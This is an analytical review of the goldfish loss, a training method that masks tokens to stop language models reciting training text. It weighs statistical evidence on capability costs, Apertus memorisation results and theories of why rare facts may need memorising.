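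But the ARC-Challenge scores suggest a simpler explanation for the goldfish model's deficit. All four changes lowered the score on this test, including two that did not lower average accuracy. The standard 1B model had the highest ARC-Challenge score of the seven 1B models that the team reported, and also the highest on CommonsenseQA, where the scores are close to what guessing would give. It may have scored high on both tests by chance. Because it is the baseline for every comparison at 1B, that would make every alternative look worse. The 1B goldfish model's two largest deficits are on those two tests.

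### Many tests, many chances

With seven tests at three sizes, there are 21 accuracy comparisons. If the loss had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is

$$1-0.95^{21} \approx 66\%$$

The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each gap must exceed about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. Only the MMLU gap at 8B does, and letter preference may explain it. The MMLU gap at 1B, also in the goldfish model's favour, falls just short at 2.8 standard errors. None of the 15 gaps on the other five tests would be significant even without the correction.

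Another approach is to ignore the size of the gaps and count wins. At 8B, the goldfish model had the higher plain accuracy on six tests out of seven. If each test were a fair coin toss, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have a probability of

$$2\times\frac{7+1}{2^7} = 0.125$$

This calculation, a sign test, does not give a significant result. At 3B, the goldfish model won one test out of seven, which is equally strong evidence that the loss does harm. With three sizes, there is a one in three chance that at least one would show a split of six to one or more extreme if the loss had no effect.

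Even 0.125 overstates the evidence, because wins from the same pair of models are not independent. Running more tests on that pair would not fix this.

Miller notes that researchers usually print the best score in bold without testing whether the difference is significant. The table of goldfish results does the same, which makes a gap of 0.01 points on HellaSwag look like a real advantage.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

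None of the average differences is significant, but this doesn't show that the goldfish loss does no harm to downstream capability. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which concerns similar claims about compressed models, points out that a small enough test can't detect any difference. A developer could make any training method look harmless by testing it on only 20 questions.

The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is −1.8 to +1.0 points at 1B, −1.9 to +0.8 at 3B and −0.8 to +1.9 at 8B, counting only question-sampling error and without pairing results by question. At 1B, the goldfish loss could have lowered the average score by nearly two points or raised it by one. Seed variation adds further uncertainty.

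To show that a loss of capability is small, researchers have to start from the assumption that it is large and test whether they can reject it. In equivalence testing, they first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two tests, one for a difference at least that large in each direction, and can claim equivalence only if they reject both possibilities. This requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie within the margin on either side of zero. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error rate.

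The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, ten pairs of designs were all equivalent at a margin of 0.03 nats of loss, but only five were at 0.02. The paper also includes a design known to be different, whose loss was 0.033 nats lower than the best of the others. The 90% interval for that gap excluded zero, so the measurements were sensitive enough to detect a real difference of that size.

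The 90% intervals for the goldfish comparison are −1.6 to +0.7 at 1B, −1.7 to +0.6 at 3B and −0.6 to +1.7 at 8B. All three lie within a margin of two points, but none lies within a margin of one. The two-point result is weaker than it looks because the intervals don't account for seed variation and nobody chose the margin before seeing the scores.

### An experiment that could establish a small cost

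Suppose a developer wants to be sure that the goldfish loss lowers average accuracy by less than half a point. On the five tests above, half a point is about what a 1B model would gain from being 13% larger. The developer would welcome a gain and only needs to rule out a drop of that size. This takes just one of the two statistical tests, and is called a non-inferiority test.

Two models that share a seed, one trained with each loss, should count as one observation. Each new pair uses a new seed for both the initial parameters and the data order. With a hashed mask, each pair should also use a new table of random numbers, since otherwise the result might depend on which tokens one mask happened to hide.

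The number of pairs depends on $s$, the standard deviation of the average difference from one pair to the next. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained to act in simulated grid worlds, gives a general formula for detecting a true difference of $\delta$ in 80% of experiments:

$$\text{pairs} \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}$$

To rule out a cost in one direction, the developer replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and sets $\delta$ to the margin. With $s=0.5$ and a margin of 0.5, the formula gives 6.2 pairs. But the formula treats $s$ as known, and the developer would have to estimate it from the same few pairs, which raises the requirement to eight pairs. The table includes this correction and assumes the true difference is zero.

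| Standard deviation between pairs, s | Pairs needed to show a cost below 0.5 points | Pairs needed to show a difference below 0.5 points in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 19 |
| 1.0 | 26 | 36 |

The first row comes from the three baseline runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Their average scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, which implies a standard deviation of 0.36 for the difference between two independent runs. Three runs are far too few to estimate that figure reliably, and the true value could easily be twice as high. The variation can be larger on a single test. In the same paper, the effect of a new training method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across three paired seeds. A sensible plan would be to train four pairs, use them to estimate $s$, and then fix the total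 number of pairs before looking at which loss is ahead.

Eight pairs at 1B would take about 9,600 GPU-hours at the speed Xu and colleagues reported, well below the 23,000 that Heineman and colleagues used for their twenty 1B models. Eight pairs at 8B would take about 49,000 GPU-hours. If the true loss were a quarter of a point instead of zero, the developer would need about 26 pairs to show that it is within the margin, even with $s=0.5$.

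The developer can reduce $s$ without training more models. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging the scores of several saved versions from the end of each run generally made comparisons more reliable. They also recommend measuring the probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer, instead of only whether that answer ranks first. For 1B models trained on 100 billion tokens, this raised the ratio of real differences to noise from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU. These results aren't in accuracy points, so the developer would need a separate margin for them.

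If the goldfish loss consistently affects some questions and not others, the result will depend on which ones the tests contain, however many seeds are used. Saving every answer would allow the analysis to account for this. The experiment should also include a few standard models trained on noticeably less text. If the tests could not distinguish those from the full standard models, finding no difference with the goldfish loss would be little evidence that it leaves capability intact.

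## Does the result hold for large models trained on trillions of tokens?

The goldfish loss prevented recitation in a large-scale test, but nobody has measured its effect on capability at that scale. The Swiss AI Initiative used it to train the Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Neither model could recite ordinary book passages that had appeared up to 128 times in its training data. But there is no version of either model trained with the standard loss for comparison, and the evidence cited to show that they retained their performance is the 83-billion-token comparison described above.

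### Recall after 15 trillion tokens

With $k=50$ and $h=50$, about 300 billion of the 15 trillion tokens did not count in the loss. To measure memorisation, Hernández-Cano and colleagues added passages from Project Gutenberg books to the training data, repeating each one between 1 and 128 times. After training, they gave the models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. The table shows the average Rouge-L scores for 500-token prompts, from *Apertus*, the 2026 conference version of their report. The first row is for passages that were not in the training data.

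| Times seen in training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.179 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 0.179 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| 16 | 0.177 | 0.184 |
| 32 | 0.182 | 0.185 |
| 64 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 0.183 | 0.188 |

The 70B model's scores on passages seen 0 and 128 times differed by 0.010, or five tokens out of 500. Longer prompts barely helped. With 5,000 tokens of context, the model scored 0.194 on passages it had seen 128 times and 0.186 on unseen ones.

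The team also measured the longest unbroken match, which Rouge-L doesn't measure. In the 70B model, this averaged 1.0% of the continuation (about five tokens) for unseen passages and 1.3% (about six or seven tokens) for those seen 128 times. The average match was therefore shorter than a full sentence, even though $k=50$ leaves many sentences without a masked token.

Low scores could also come from repetitive output, because a model stuck in a loop scores badly whether or not it has memorised the passage. When the 70B model always chose its most probable next token, it tended to fall into loops, and only 23% of the tokens in its continuations of unseen passages were distinct, compared with 54% in the real text. The team therefore repeated the test with random sampling. This raised the share of distinct tokens to about 50%, but Rouge-L stayed between 0.175 and 0.180. Random sampling also makes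 exact recitation harder, but the two tests together make it unlikely that loops explain the low scores.

Models trained with the standard loss also become repetitive on passages they can't recall, so finding out whether the goldfish loss made this repetition more common would require a version of Apertus trained with the standard loss.

### The passages that got through

Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, 22 had a Rouge-L score of 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. These works appear many times elsewhere in the 15 trillion tokens, often with a slightly different layout.

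Hernández-Cano and colleagues blame the hashed mask's weakness with near-duplicates. Their Gutenberg text starts a new line about every 21.5 tokens, while web copies break lines in different places, which changes the hash. A space at the start of a line can also change the hash by altering how the tokeniser splits a word.

We can estimate how much this matters. A window of 50 tokens contains at least two of Gutenberg's line breaks, so a web copy with a different layout has a different hash at nearly every position. The two masks are then largely unrelated, and the chance that both hide a given token is 1 in 2,500. For a 500-token passage, the chance that no token is hidden in both copies is

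$$\left(1-\frac{1}{50^2}\right)^{500}\approx 0.82$$

Each copy has about ten masked tokens, but in 82% of cases the model can learn the whole passage from the two together.

A smaller $h$ would have helped. If the web copy has no line breaks within paragraphs, about 40% of the hash windows in the Gutenberg copy would also have none at $h=13$, so the masks would agree there. A 500-token passage would then have about four shared gaps. Removing line breaks and extra spaces before hashing would fix most of the problem at any $h$.

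The 22 failures are only 0.2% of the passages, and the works named are in the public domain. But the same failure could occur with a copyrighted song or speech that many websites have posted in different layouts. The failure rate for obscure Gutenberg books is a poor guide to the rate for texts like these, which users are most likely to ask for.

The team also found high scores on tables, recipe lists and contents pages. It considers these false positives, because a model can reproduce much of a repetitive list by learning its format.

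### Did the goldfish loss cause the low recall?

Without a standard-loss version of Apertus, even the memorisation result is hard to attribute entirely to the goldfish loss. The standard 8B model that Xu and colleagues trained on 83 billion tokens recited nearly everything it had seen 128 times. Each of those passages recurred about every 650 million tokens on average. The Apertus team added one set of passages during the first 9 trillion tokens of training and another between 9 and 12 trillion. If evenly spaced, 128 repeats of a passage in the first set were about 70 billion tokens apart. That gave the model far more time to forget the passage between repeats, so a standard model might also have recited less.

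Among the 5% of passages that the models reproduced best, they recalled the earlier set better than the later one. If forgetting were the main cause of the low scores, we would expect the opposite. However, the team warns that the text in the two sets may differ in complexity.

The continued-training experiment in *Democratizing AI* is more direct evidence that the loss works in models of this size. The team put 200 Wikipedia articles in each of four groups, trained on three of the groups for one, four or six passes, and kept the fourth as a control. It then counted how often a model reproduced the last 50 tokens of an article exactly.

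With the standard loss, existing Llama models of 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% of the articles after six passes, while Llama 2 70B memorised 47% and Llama 3.1 70B memorised 67%. Models of this larger size memorised around 5% of articles after a single pass, so removing duplicates from the training data would not fully prevent memorisation in a large model. The goldfish loss at $k=2$ reduced recall to about the level of the control articles.

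This experiment properly compares the two losses at 70B, but its settings were far from those of Apertus. All the passes happened within 50 updates, which left the model little time to forget. The mask was also far denser, with $k=2$ instead of $k=50$. The chance that 50 consecutive tokens contain no masked token is less than one in a quadrillion at $k=2$, but 36% at $k=50$. The experiment therefore can't show that a 2% mask would work as well on a 70B model.

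The control articles also give some idea of how much a standard model can recite from ordinary pretraining. Llama 3.1 405B could complete more than 10% of them before the experiment began. The smaller models in the family showed no such recall, though they had almost certainly been trained on Wikipedia too. So a 70B model trained with the standard loss does not necessarily recite much of its training data, even from Wikipedia.

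This result also supports the team's explanation that the 405B model's recall rose slightly under the goldfish loss because the model had seen Wikipedia earlier. But the team ran the 405B experiment only once, compared with three times at 70B. It also suspects that its training settings, which were the same for all sizes, did not suit the largest model.

The goldfish loss probably explains much of Apertus's low recall, since it reduced recall in direct comparisons at 8B and 70B. But no one knows how much text Apertus would have recited without it.

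The Llama experiments offer no evidence about capability because they measured exact recall, and no perplexity or benchmark scores were reported for the goldfish models. The training was also too short to be a good test of lasting damage, at 100 updates of 128 sequences each, or about 26 million tokens if each sequence had 2,048 tokens.

### The evidence for retained performance

The Apertus report says in its abstract that the goldfish loss suppresses recall "while retaining downstream task performance", and in its introduction that the first evaluation at this scale demonstrates both effects. But for performance, the report relies on an appendix table that contains Xu and colleagues' comparison of 1B, 3B and 8B models, with identical scores. The conference version keeps the claim and cites its own appendix table, which is part of the same set of Llama experiments on 83 billion tokens.

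Apertus's 8B model trained on 180 times as much text as the 8B models in those experiments, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter instead of 10. Its 70B model is nearly nine times larger than the largest model in the comparison. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggested that goldfish loss may even improve models "at scale" because the 8B goldfish model scored better, but that comparison only went up to 8 billion parameters and 83 billion tokens.

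There is a theoretical reason to expect little harm. The scaling law used earlier predicts that losing 2% of 15 trillion tokens would raise the loss by between 0.0002 and 0.0005 nats, depending on the constants. This is a rough extrapolation, because the runs behind the formula used at most about 500 billion tokens, but it is clear that removing a fixed share of the text matters less as the total grows. Even if someone trained a standard version for comparison, a difference this small would be indistinguishable from the variation between seeds.

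However, the formula does not cover the harm from hiding the same continuation every time a sequence recurs, and sequences recur more often in 15 trillion tokens than in 83 billion. If the loss damages a large model, this repeated hiding is a more likely cause than the missing 2%.

The amount of compute a direct test would need helps explain why nobody has done one. At the 8B model's reported training speed of about 7,000 tokens per second per GPU, training a standard version of the model would take about 600,000 GPU-hours. The 70B run took about 6 million GPU-hours.

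A partial test would need much less compute. The team kept the learning rate constant for most of training, lowered it only over the last 1.5 trillion tokens, and released intermediate versions of the models. Other researchers could take the 8B model from just before that final phase and finish training it twice, once with each loss. Each run would take roughly 60,000 GPU-hours. This would show the mask's effect during the last tenth of training, but not any damage from the first nine tenths.

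### Comparisons that changed several things at once

The Apertus team compared its training recipe with standard ones, and its recipe did better each time. But the goldfish loss was only one of several changes in that recipe. The others included AdEMAMix, an optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into parameter updates) with a longer memory of past updates than the usual AdamW, and xIELU, a new activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer).

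The first comparison was the 3B one mentioned earlier, which used the team's own data. The team then retrained OLMo 2, a family of fully open models, on exactly the same text that the original runs used in their first 20,000 updates.

| Comparison | Tokens | Standard recipe's loss | Apertus recipe's loss | What changed besides the goldfish loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-style, 3B | 100 billion | 1.906 | 1.843 | Optimiser, activation, normalisation, learning-rate schedule, attention between documents |
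| OLMo 2, 1B | 40 billion | About 2.84 | About 2.75 | Optimiser, activation, normalisation, removal of another loss term |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 80 billion | About 2.56 | About 2.51 | The same as at 1B |

The OLMo 2 comparisons are cleaner because both recipes used the same learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of layers. The Apertus recipe matched the original OLMo 2 recipe's loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1B parameters and 30% fewer at 7B. But the recipes still differed in four ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one change.

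A separate set of experiments could have isolated the effect of the goldfish loss. The team trained 1.5B-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one thing at a time. The baseline had a loss of 2.037. Changing the schedule lowered it to 2.033, AdEMAMix to 2.002 and xIELU to 1.997, while blocking attention between documents made no difference. The team reports merging the changes that had improved on the baseline and lists the goldfish loss among them, but the published table has no result for the goldfish loss.

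The individual improvements at 1.5B add up to 0.079 nats, more than the 0.063 gained by the full recipe at 3B. The changes other than the goldfish loss could therefore account for the whole gain. The goldfish loss might explain the 0.016 difference, but the difference could just as well arise because the improvements overlap or are smaller in a larger model. The scaling law predicts that the missing signal raises the loss by less than 0.002 nats, far too little to identify in a comparison like this.

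The reported training loss may also omit the masked tokens, where damage would be most likely to appear. But they are 2% of the text, so if the model's loss on them were half a nat higher than on the rest, including them would raise the average by only 0.01 nats.

These comparisons show that a developer can use the goldfish loss and still have a model that learns faster than a conventional one. They also rule out a drop in performance large enough to cancel the gains from the other changes, but those gains could easily hide a smaller drop.

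### Benchmark scores against other models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus and other open base models with the same software. The next table gives some of the results. The language average covers six tests, including HellaSwag, ARC, PIQA and WinoGrande. The factual average covers seven, including MMLU and tests of regional knowledge in many languages.

| Model | Language average | Factual average | MMLU |
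|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 51.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

Apertus 8B is competitive with models of its size, which it probably wouldn't be if its loss function had badly damaged general ability. But the scores provide almost no evidence about a drop of one or two points, because the models also differ in their training data.

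Apertus's strengths and weaknesses reflect its training data. About 40% of the text is in languages other than English, and the team left out websites that had opted out of AI training. On XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense, Apertus 70B scored 69.8% and OLMo 2 32B, which has no multilingual focus, scored 60.1%. On ARC, which is in English, OLMo 2 scored 76.2% and Apertus scored 70.6%. The goldfish loss is unlikely to explain a pattern that follows the languages so closely.

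A fine-tuning experiment in *Apertus* shows how strongly data can affect scores. The experiment fine-tuned an Apertus 8B model, already trained on 10 trillion tokens, on two versions of the same instruction collection. Removing the parts with restrictive licences lowered the MMLU score from 53.8% to 39.1%. Both fine-tuning runs started from the same model pretrained with the goldfish loss, so the loss did not cause the drop. A data effect this large would hide any effect of the loss of the size seen in the matched comparisons.

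### The same loss with new data

In October 2026 the Swiss developers released Apertus 1.5. They continued training the original models, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). They kept the goldfish loss with the same settings and extended it to images and audio.

Extending the mask to images and audio was straightforward because Apertus 1.5 turns both into tokens. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, of which the mask would hide about 20, and a minute of audio becomes 2,400, of which it would hide about 48. The models learned to predict these tokens only in the first stage of the new training. Later stages used images and audio only as context for predicting text. The released models can't generate either, so masking them does little to protect the owners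 of pictures and recordings. Unlike the first Apertus report, the Apertus 1.5 report has no section on memorisation in its evaluation chapter.

The new release also has no version trained with the standard loss, but it shows how much a model's scores can change while the loss function stays the same. The 8B base model's average on eight tests of reasoning, mathematics and code rose from 34.0% to 53.1%. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 48.6% to 81.8%. The new text data contained much more mathematics and code, especially in the last stage of training. The goldfish loss was therefore not the main cause of the original model's weakness in these subjects.

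### Why is the 70B model not better?

The Apertus 70B result is harder to explain. Its factual average was only 2.0 points above that of Apertus 8B, while the gain from the smaller to the larger model was 13.5 points for Llama 3.1 and 13.9 for Qwen2.5. We would expect this pattern if larger models depend more on memorisation for their factual knowledge and the goldfish loss interferes with that memorisation.

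Another possible explanation is that the 70B model's learning rate was too low throughout training. Its developers, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, suspected this, and Xu, Turki and colleagues also consider it likely. The peak rate was 0.00001, one eleventh of the 8B model's, and lowering the rate at the end of training did not produce the clear improvement it usually does.

The continued training gives this explanation some support. The team doubled the 70B model's peak learning rate and kept the goldfish loss. The model's CommonsenseQA score rose from 53.8% to 66.8%, while the 8B model's stayed at 62.3%. The 70B model's score on a version of MMLU that allows reasoning before answering rose from 61.8% to 67.0%. So the 70B model could still learn a good deal with the same loss, though some of the gain may have come from the new data.

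However, the 70B model's lead over the 8B model on that version of MMLU only grew from 2.5 to 4.1 points. The 8B model got twice as much additional text, and the higher learning rate at 70B was still low. A poor learning rate seems the more likely cause of the 70B model's disappointing scores, because the team saw independent signs of it during training. But a loss of factual knowledge would produce similar scores, and no experiment at this size separates the two causes.

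## Could the cost fall on knowledge that standard benchmarks miss?

Suppressing memorisation could reduce a model's knowledge in ways that the benchmarks used so far would probably not show. They mostly test everyday situations and school science, which web text covers many times over. The best theoretical case for memorisation concerns information that appears only once or twice in the training data. Simple arithmetic suggests that masking one token in fifty would remove little of this rare knowledge, while masking one in four could remove much more. None of the matched comparisons measured the loss of rare knowledge at either rate.

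### Why a learner may have to memorise rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes its argument about classifiers, which assign a label such as "bird" to an input such as a photograph. Each label covers many types of example, such as different species seen from different angles. In long-tailed data, a few types are common and many are rare, but the rare types together make up much of the total, so some types appear exactly once in the training data.

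Feldman measures how far a model has memorised the label of an example $i$ by asking how much worse it would do on that example without having trained on it:

$$\text{mem}(i)=P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training})-P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

Whether memorising a label is worthwhile depends on how common its type is. Suppose that 100 of a learner's 1,000 training examples are the only ones of their type. Fifty of those types each make up one in 1,000 of all cases, and the other fifty each make up one in 100,000. If the learner would otherwise get these types wrong, memorising all 100 labels raises its accuracy on new cases by

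$$50\times 0.001+50\times 0.00001=0.0505$$

or about five points. Nearly all of the gain comes from the more common fifty. But the learner has seen every one of these types once, so it can't tell which fifty those are. To gain the five points it has to memorise all 100 labels, including those of oddities that it will almost never meet again.

Feldman proves more generally that each once-seen example a learner gets wrong adds at least $\tau$ to the learner's error, where $\tau$ is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. In the example above, $\tau$ is 0.000505. Feldman also analyses a more realistic case with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, in which the frequency of the $i$th most common type is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their type, and $\tau$ is about 0.47/50,000. A learner that guessed the labels of these examples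 at random from ten options would lose about $0.17\times 0.47\times 0.9$, or 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner gets about 15% wrong here.

### A test on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real data. They trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training images in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They could then compare the networks trained on a particular image with those trained without it.

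They found 1,015 pairs of training and test images in which the networks had substantially memorised the training image and this raised their accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those each depended on a single training image. They then trained new networks without the training images in these pairs and averaged the results over 100 runs.

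| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy without the influential ones | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% | 2.54 |
| The 888 affected | 72.14% | 45.38% | 26.76 |

The affected images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. The drop looks modest on average but was severe on one question in eleven, and the worry is that the goldfish loss could have a similar effect.

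Some of the effect is an artefact, because the most influential training images were almost always near-duplicates of a test image or came from the same series of photographs. However, over 80% of the influences were weaker than these. The size of the effect also depends on the data. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, removing the 32% of training images that the networks had memorised most lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. On handwritten digits, which vary little, the team found only 35 pairs of training and test images with a strong influence.

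### How much a mask could remove

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) presents the theory closest to language models. It describes a next-symbol prediction task, meant as an abstract version of language modelling, in which every reasonably accurate learner has to store nearly all the information in many of its training examples. Real text may not behave like this task. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that Feldman's model also assumes a specific distribution of data.

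The need to memorise also shrinks as examples accumulate. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows this for several simple classification problems, and the rate of decline differs between them. Learning a fact that the training text states hundreds of times doesn't depend on any one sentence, so the long-tail argument applies mainly to facts stated once or a few times.

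The goldfish loss also hides much less from the model than removing examples does. Suppose a single web page names the founder of a village, and the name is one token long. At $k=50$, the mask has a 2% chance of covering it. Otherwise the model trains on the name as it would with the standard loss. If a mask hid 2% of the once-seen labels in Feldman's 50,000-example case, accuracy would fall by about 0.14 points instead of 7. At $k=4$, it would fall by about 1.8 points.

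Longer answers are more at risk, because missing any part of an answer can spoil it. The table shows the chance that the mask covers at least one token of an answer, assuming masking decisions are independent.

| Length of the answer | k = 50 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2% | 25% |
| 4 tokens | 8% | 68% |
| 10 tokens | 18% | 94% |
| 20 tokens | 33% | 99.7% |

A gap does not always cause a mistake. The end of a long surname is often easy to guess from its beginning, but a missing digit in a phone number or chemical formula is not.

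Suppose a standard model can answer 30% of a set of questions about facts that its training text stated once, each with a four-token answer. If masking even one of those tokens always led to a wrong answer, a goldfish model would score 27.7% at $k=50$ and 9.5% at $k=4$. The true drop should be smaller, since the model would sometimes guess the masked tokens correctly. Still, a large loss of knowledge that standard benchmarks miss is plausible at $k=4$, which Hans's team mostly used, and much less plausible at $k=50$, which Apertus used.

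Restating a fact in other words nearly removes the problem, because the hash then usually gives an independent masking decision. With two independent decisions, the chance that the mask covers a one-token answer both times is 0.04% at $k=50$ and 6% at $k=4$. Exact copies don't help when they get the same mask, but with a large $h$ even the same sentence usually gets a new mask in another document. The weakness that lets a model recite passages that appear in several layouts therefore also helps it learn facts.

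### Do recitation and useful abilities share machinery?

The arithmetic assumes that a mask harms only the facts it covers. The damage could be wider if a model recites text using the same internal parts it uses for other tasks and training against recitation weakens those parts.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, provide the best evidence of shared parts. Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends when a model's weights (its parameters) shift in a particular direction. Directions that many different texts rely on have high curvature on average. A direction that matters only for one memorised passage has low average curvature, because nearly all other text is indifferent to it. The team removed low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo 2 7B. On passages that the model had been able to recite, its success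 rate fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its other abilities suffered very unequally:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but changed by a few points at most for naming a country's largest city. The ranking by rarity is approximate, because the team took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. In mathematics, the edited model sometimes reasoned correctly and then miscalculated. On one problem about flocks of sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics questions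 of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on the computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

The edited model still did well on CommonsenseQA, so a developer who tested it only on common-sense benchmarks would have missed most of the damage. The matched comparisons of the goldfish loss relied heavily on such benchmarks.

But this was an edit to a finished model, which had no chance to adapt. It raised perplexity by 20%, from 19.04 to 22.84, compared with scaling-law estimates for the goldfish loss of 4 to 5% at $k=4$ and 0.2% at $k=50$. A goldfish model can also still use low-curvature weights during training, and at $k=50$ it trains on 98% of every passage. The edit shows that recitation and recall of facts use overlapping weights, but not that preventing a model from reciting passages will make it worse at recalling facts.

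Recitation and factual knowledge may also depend on the same tokens. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to a text, where one model trained on the text and the other saw it less or not at all. In twelve combinations of model and dataset, a tenth of the token positions accounted for 30 to 89% of the first model's total advantage. In the paper's example, "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models can predict the word "is", but only a model that has learned the number can predict the digits.

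A mask aimed at such tokens would block recitation efficiently, but it would probably also keep the model from learning many facts. The hashed mask selects tokens without regard to content, so only about one in ten of the tokens it masks should fall in that top tenth. This makes the hashed mask an inefficient way to block recitation, but the model can still learn most facts.

Other experiments suggest that recitation is easier to separate from ability. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of the 1,200 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL. The number of passages the model could recite fell from 5,540 to 473, and its WikiText perplexity improved from 10.08 to 9.16. However, they chose which heads to switch off based on the heads' effect on WikiText. They also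 measured performance only by perplexity and by prediction of a passage's last word, which would not reveal a loss of rare facts or arithmetic.

Memorisation and arithmetic seem to compete in *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025). The smallest of four toy models, with about 1,500 parameters, was right in all 40 attempts at four sums left out of its training data, but a model of that size learned only 8% of a list of 50 capital cities. The three larger models learned every capital but failed all 40 attempts at the sums. This fits the idea that preventing memorisation could help a model generalise, but the evidence is slight because the smallest model had not really learned to add. It got every addition wrong when the numbers went beyond single digits.

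### Can a model learn well without memorising anything?

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) studied this using artificial languages whose grammars they knew exactly. They trained models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on strings from a language and tested them on new strings from the same language. A model that has learned the grammar can predict part of any string in the language, so the team counts a string as memorised only when the model's loss on it falls below the lowest loss the model can reach without training on that string.

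By this measure, the models had always memorised some strings, and often many, by the time they were best at predicting new ones. They also tended to start memorising rare strings earlier. In one example with strings of three frequencies, the rarest was memorised first and the most common last, because a common string shares more of its grammar with the rest of the data. This supports Feldman's view that learners depend on memorisation most when examples are scarce.

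However, memorisation that accompanies learning isn't necessarily useful. The same team tried a training method that temporarily drops strings the model has already learned and is likely to memorise. This reduced memorisation and often improved average performance on new strings, since the models spent more of their training on harder strings. The goldfish loss doesn't select strings this way, so this result gives no reason to expect that it would improve performance.

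### What survives when the wording is lost

The BERTScore result described earlier addresses the worry about lost knowledge most directly. The goldfish model at $k=4$ scored about three quarters of the way from the control to the standard model on similarity of meaning to the true text.

But this is a poor test of rare knowledge. The scores appear to come from the experiment in which Hans and colleagues trained a 7B model on the same articles 100 times. A model has far less opportunity to learn a fact that appears only once. BERTScore also rewards general similarity, so a biography with the right profession and the wrong year of birth could still score well. The missing quarter may be mostly wording, or may include many names and dates.

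Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, made models memorise more rather than less. They mixed the standard loss with a loss computed from a sharpened version of the model's probabilities. A setting, $\alpha$, controls the mixture. At $\alpha=0$ the loss is the standard one, and higher values put more pressure on the model to memorise. They trained six models with 82 million to 27 billion parameters and inserted 50 questions with answers from each of five benchmarks into the training data.

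As $\alpha$ rose, accuracy on the inserted questions went up for every model on every benchmark. Accuracy on 950 other questions from each benchmark hardly changed, differing by at most 0.7 points between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$ in any of the 30 combinations. If extra memorisation does not affect general ability, slightly less memorisation might not affect it either.

This is weak evidence for several reasons. The experiment only increased memorisation above the normal amount, and the normal amount may be more useful than any extra. Training lasted only 449 updates with small batches, so there was little time for wider effects to develop. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. GPT-2's accuracy at $\alpha=0$ on the ARC-Easy questions outside the training data is 63.2% in one table and 45.8% in another.

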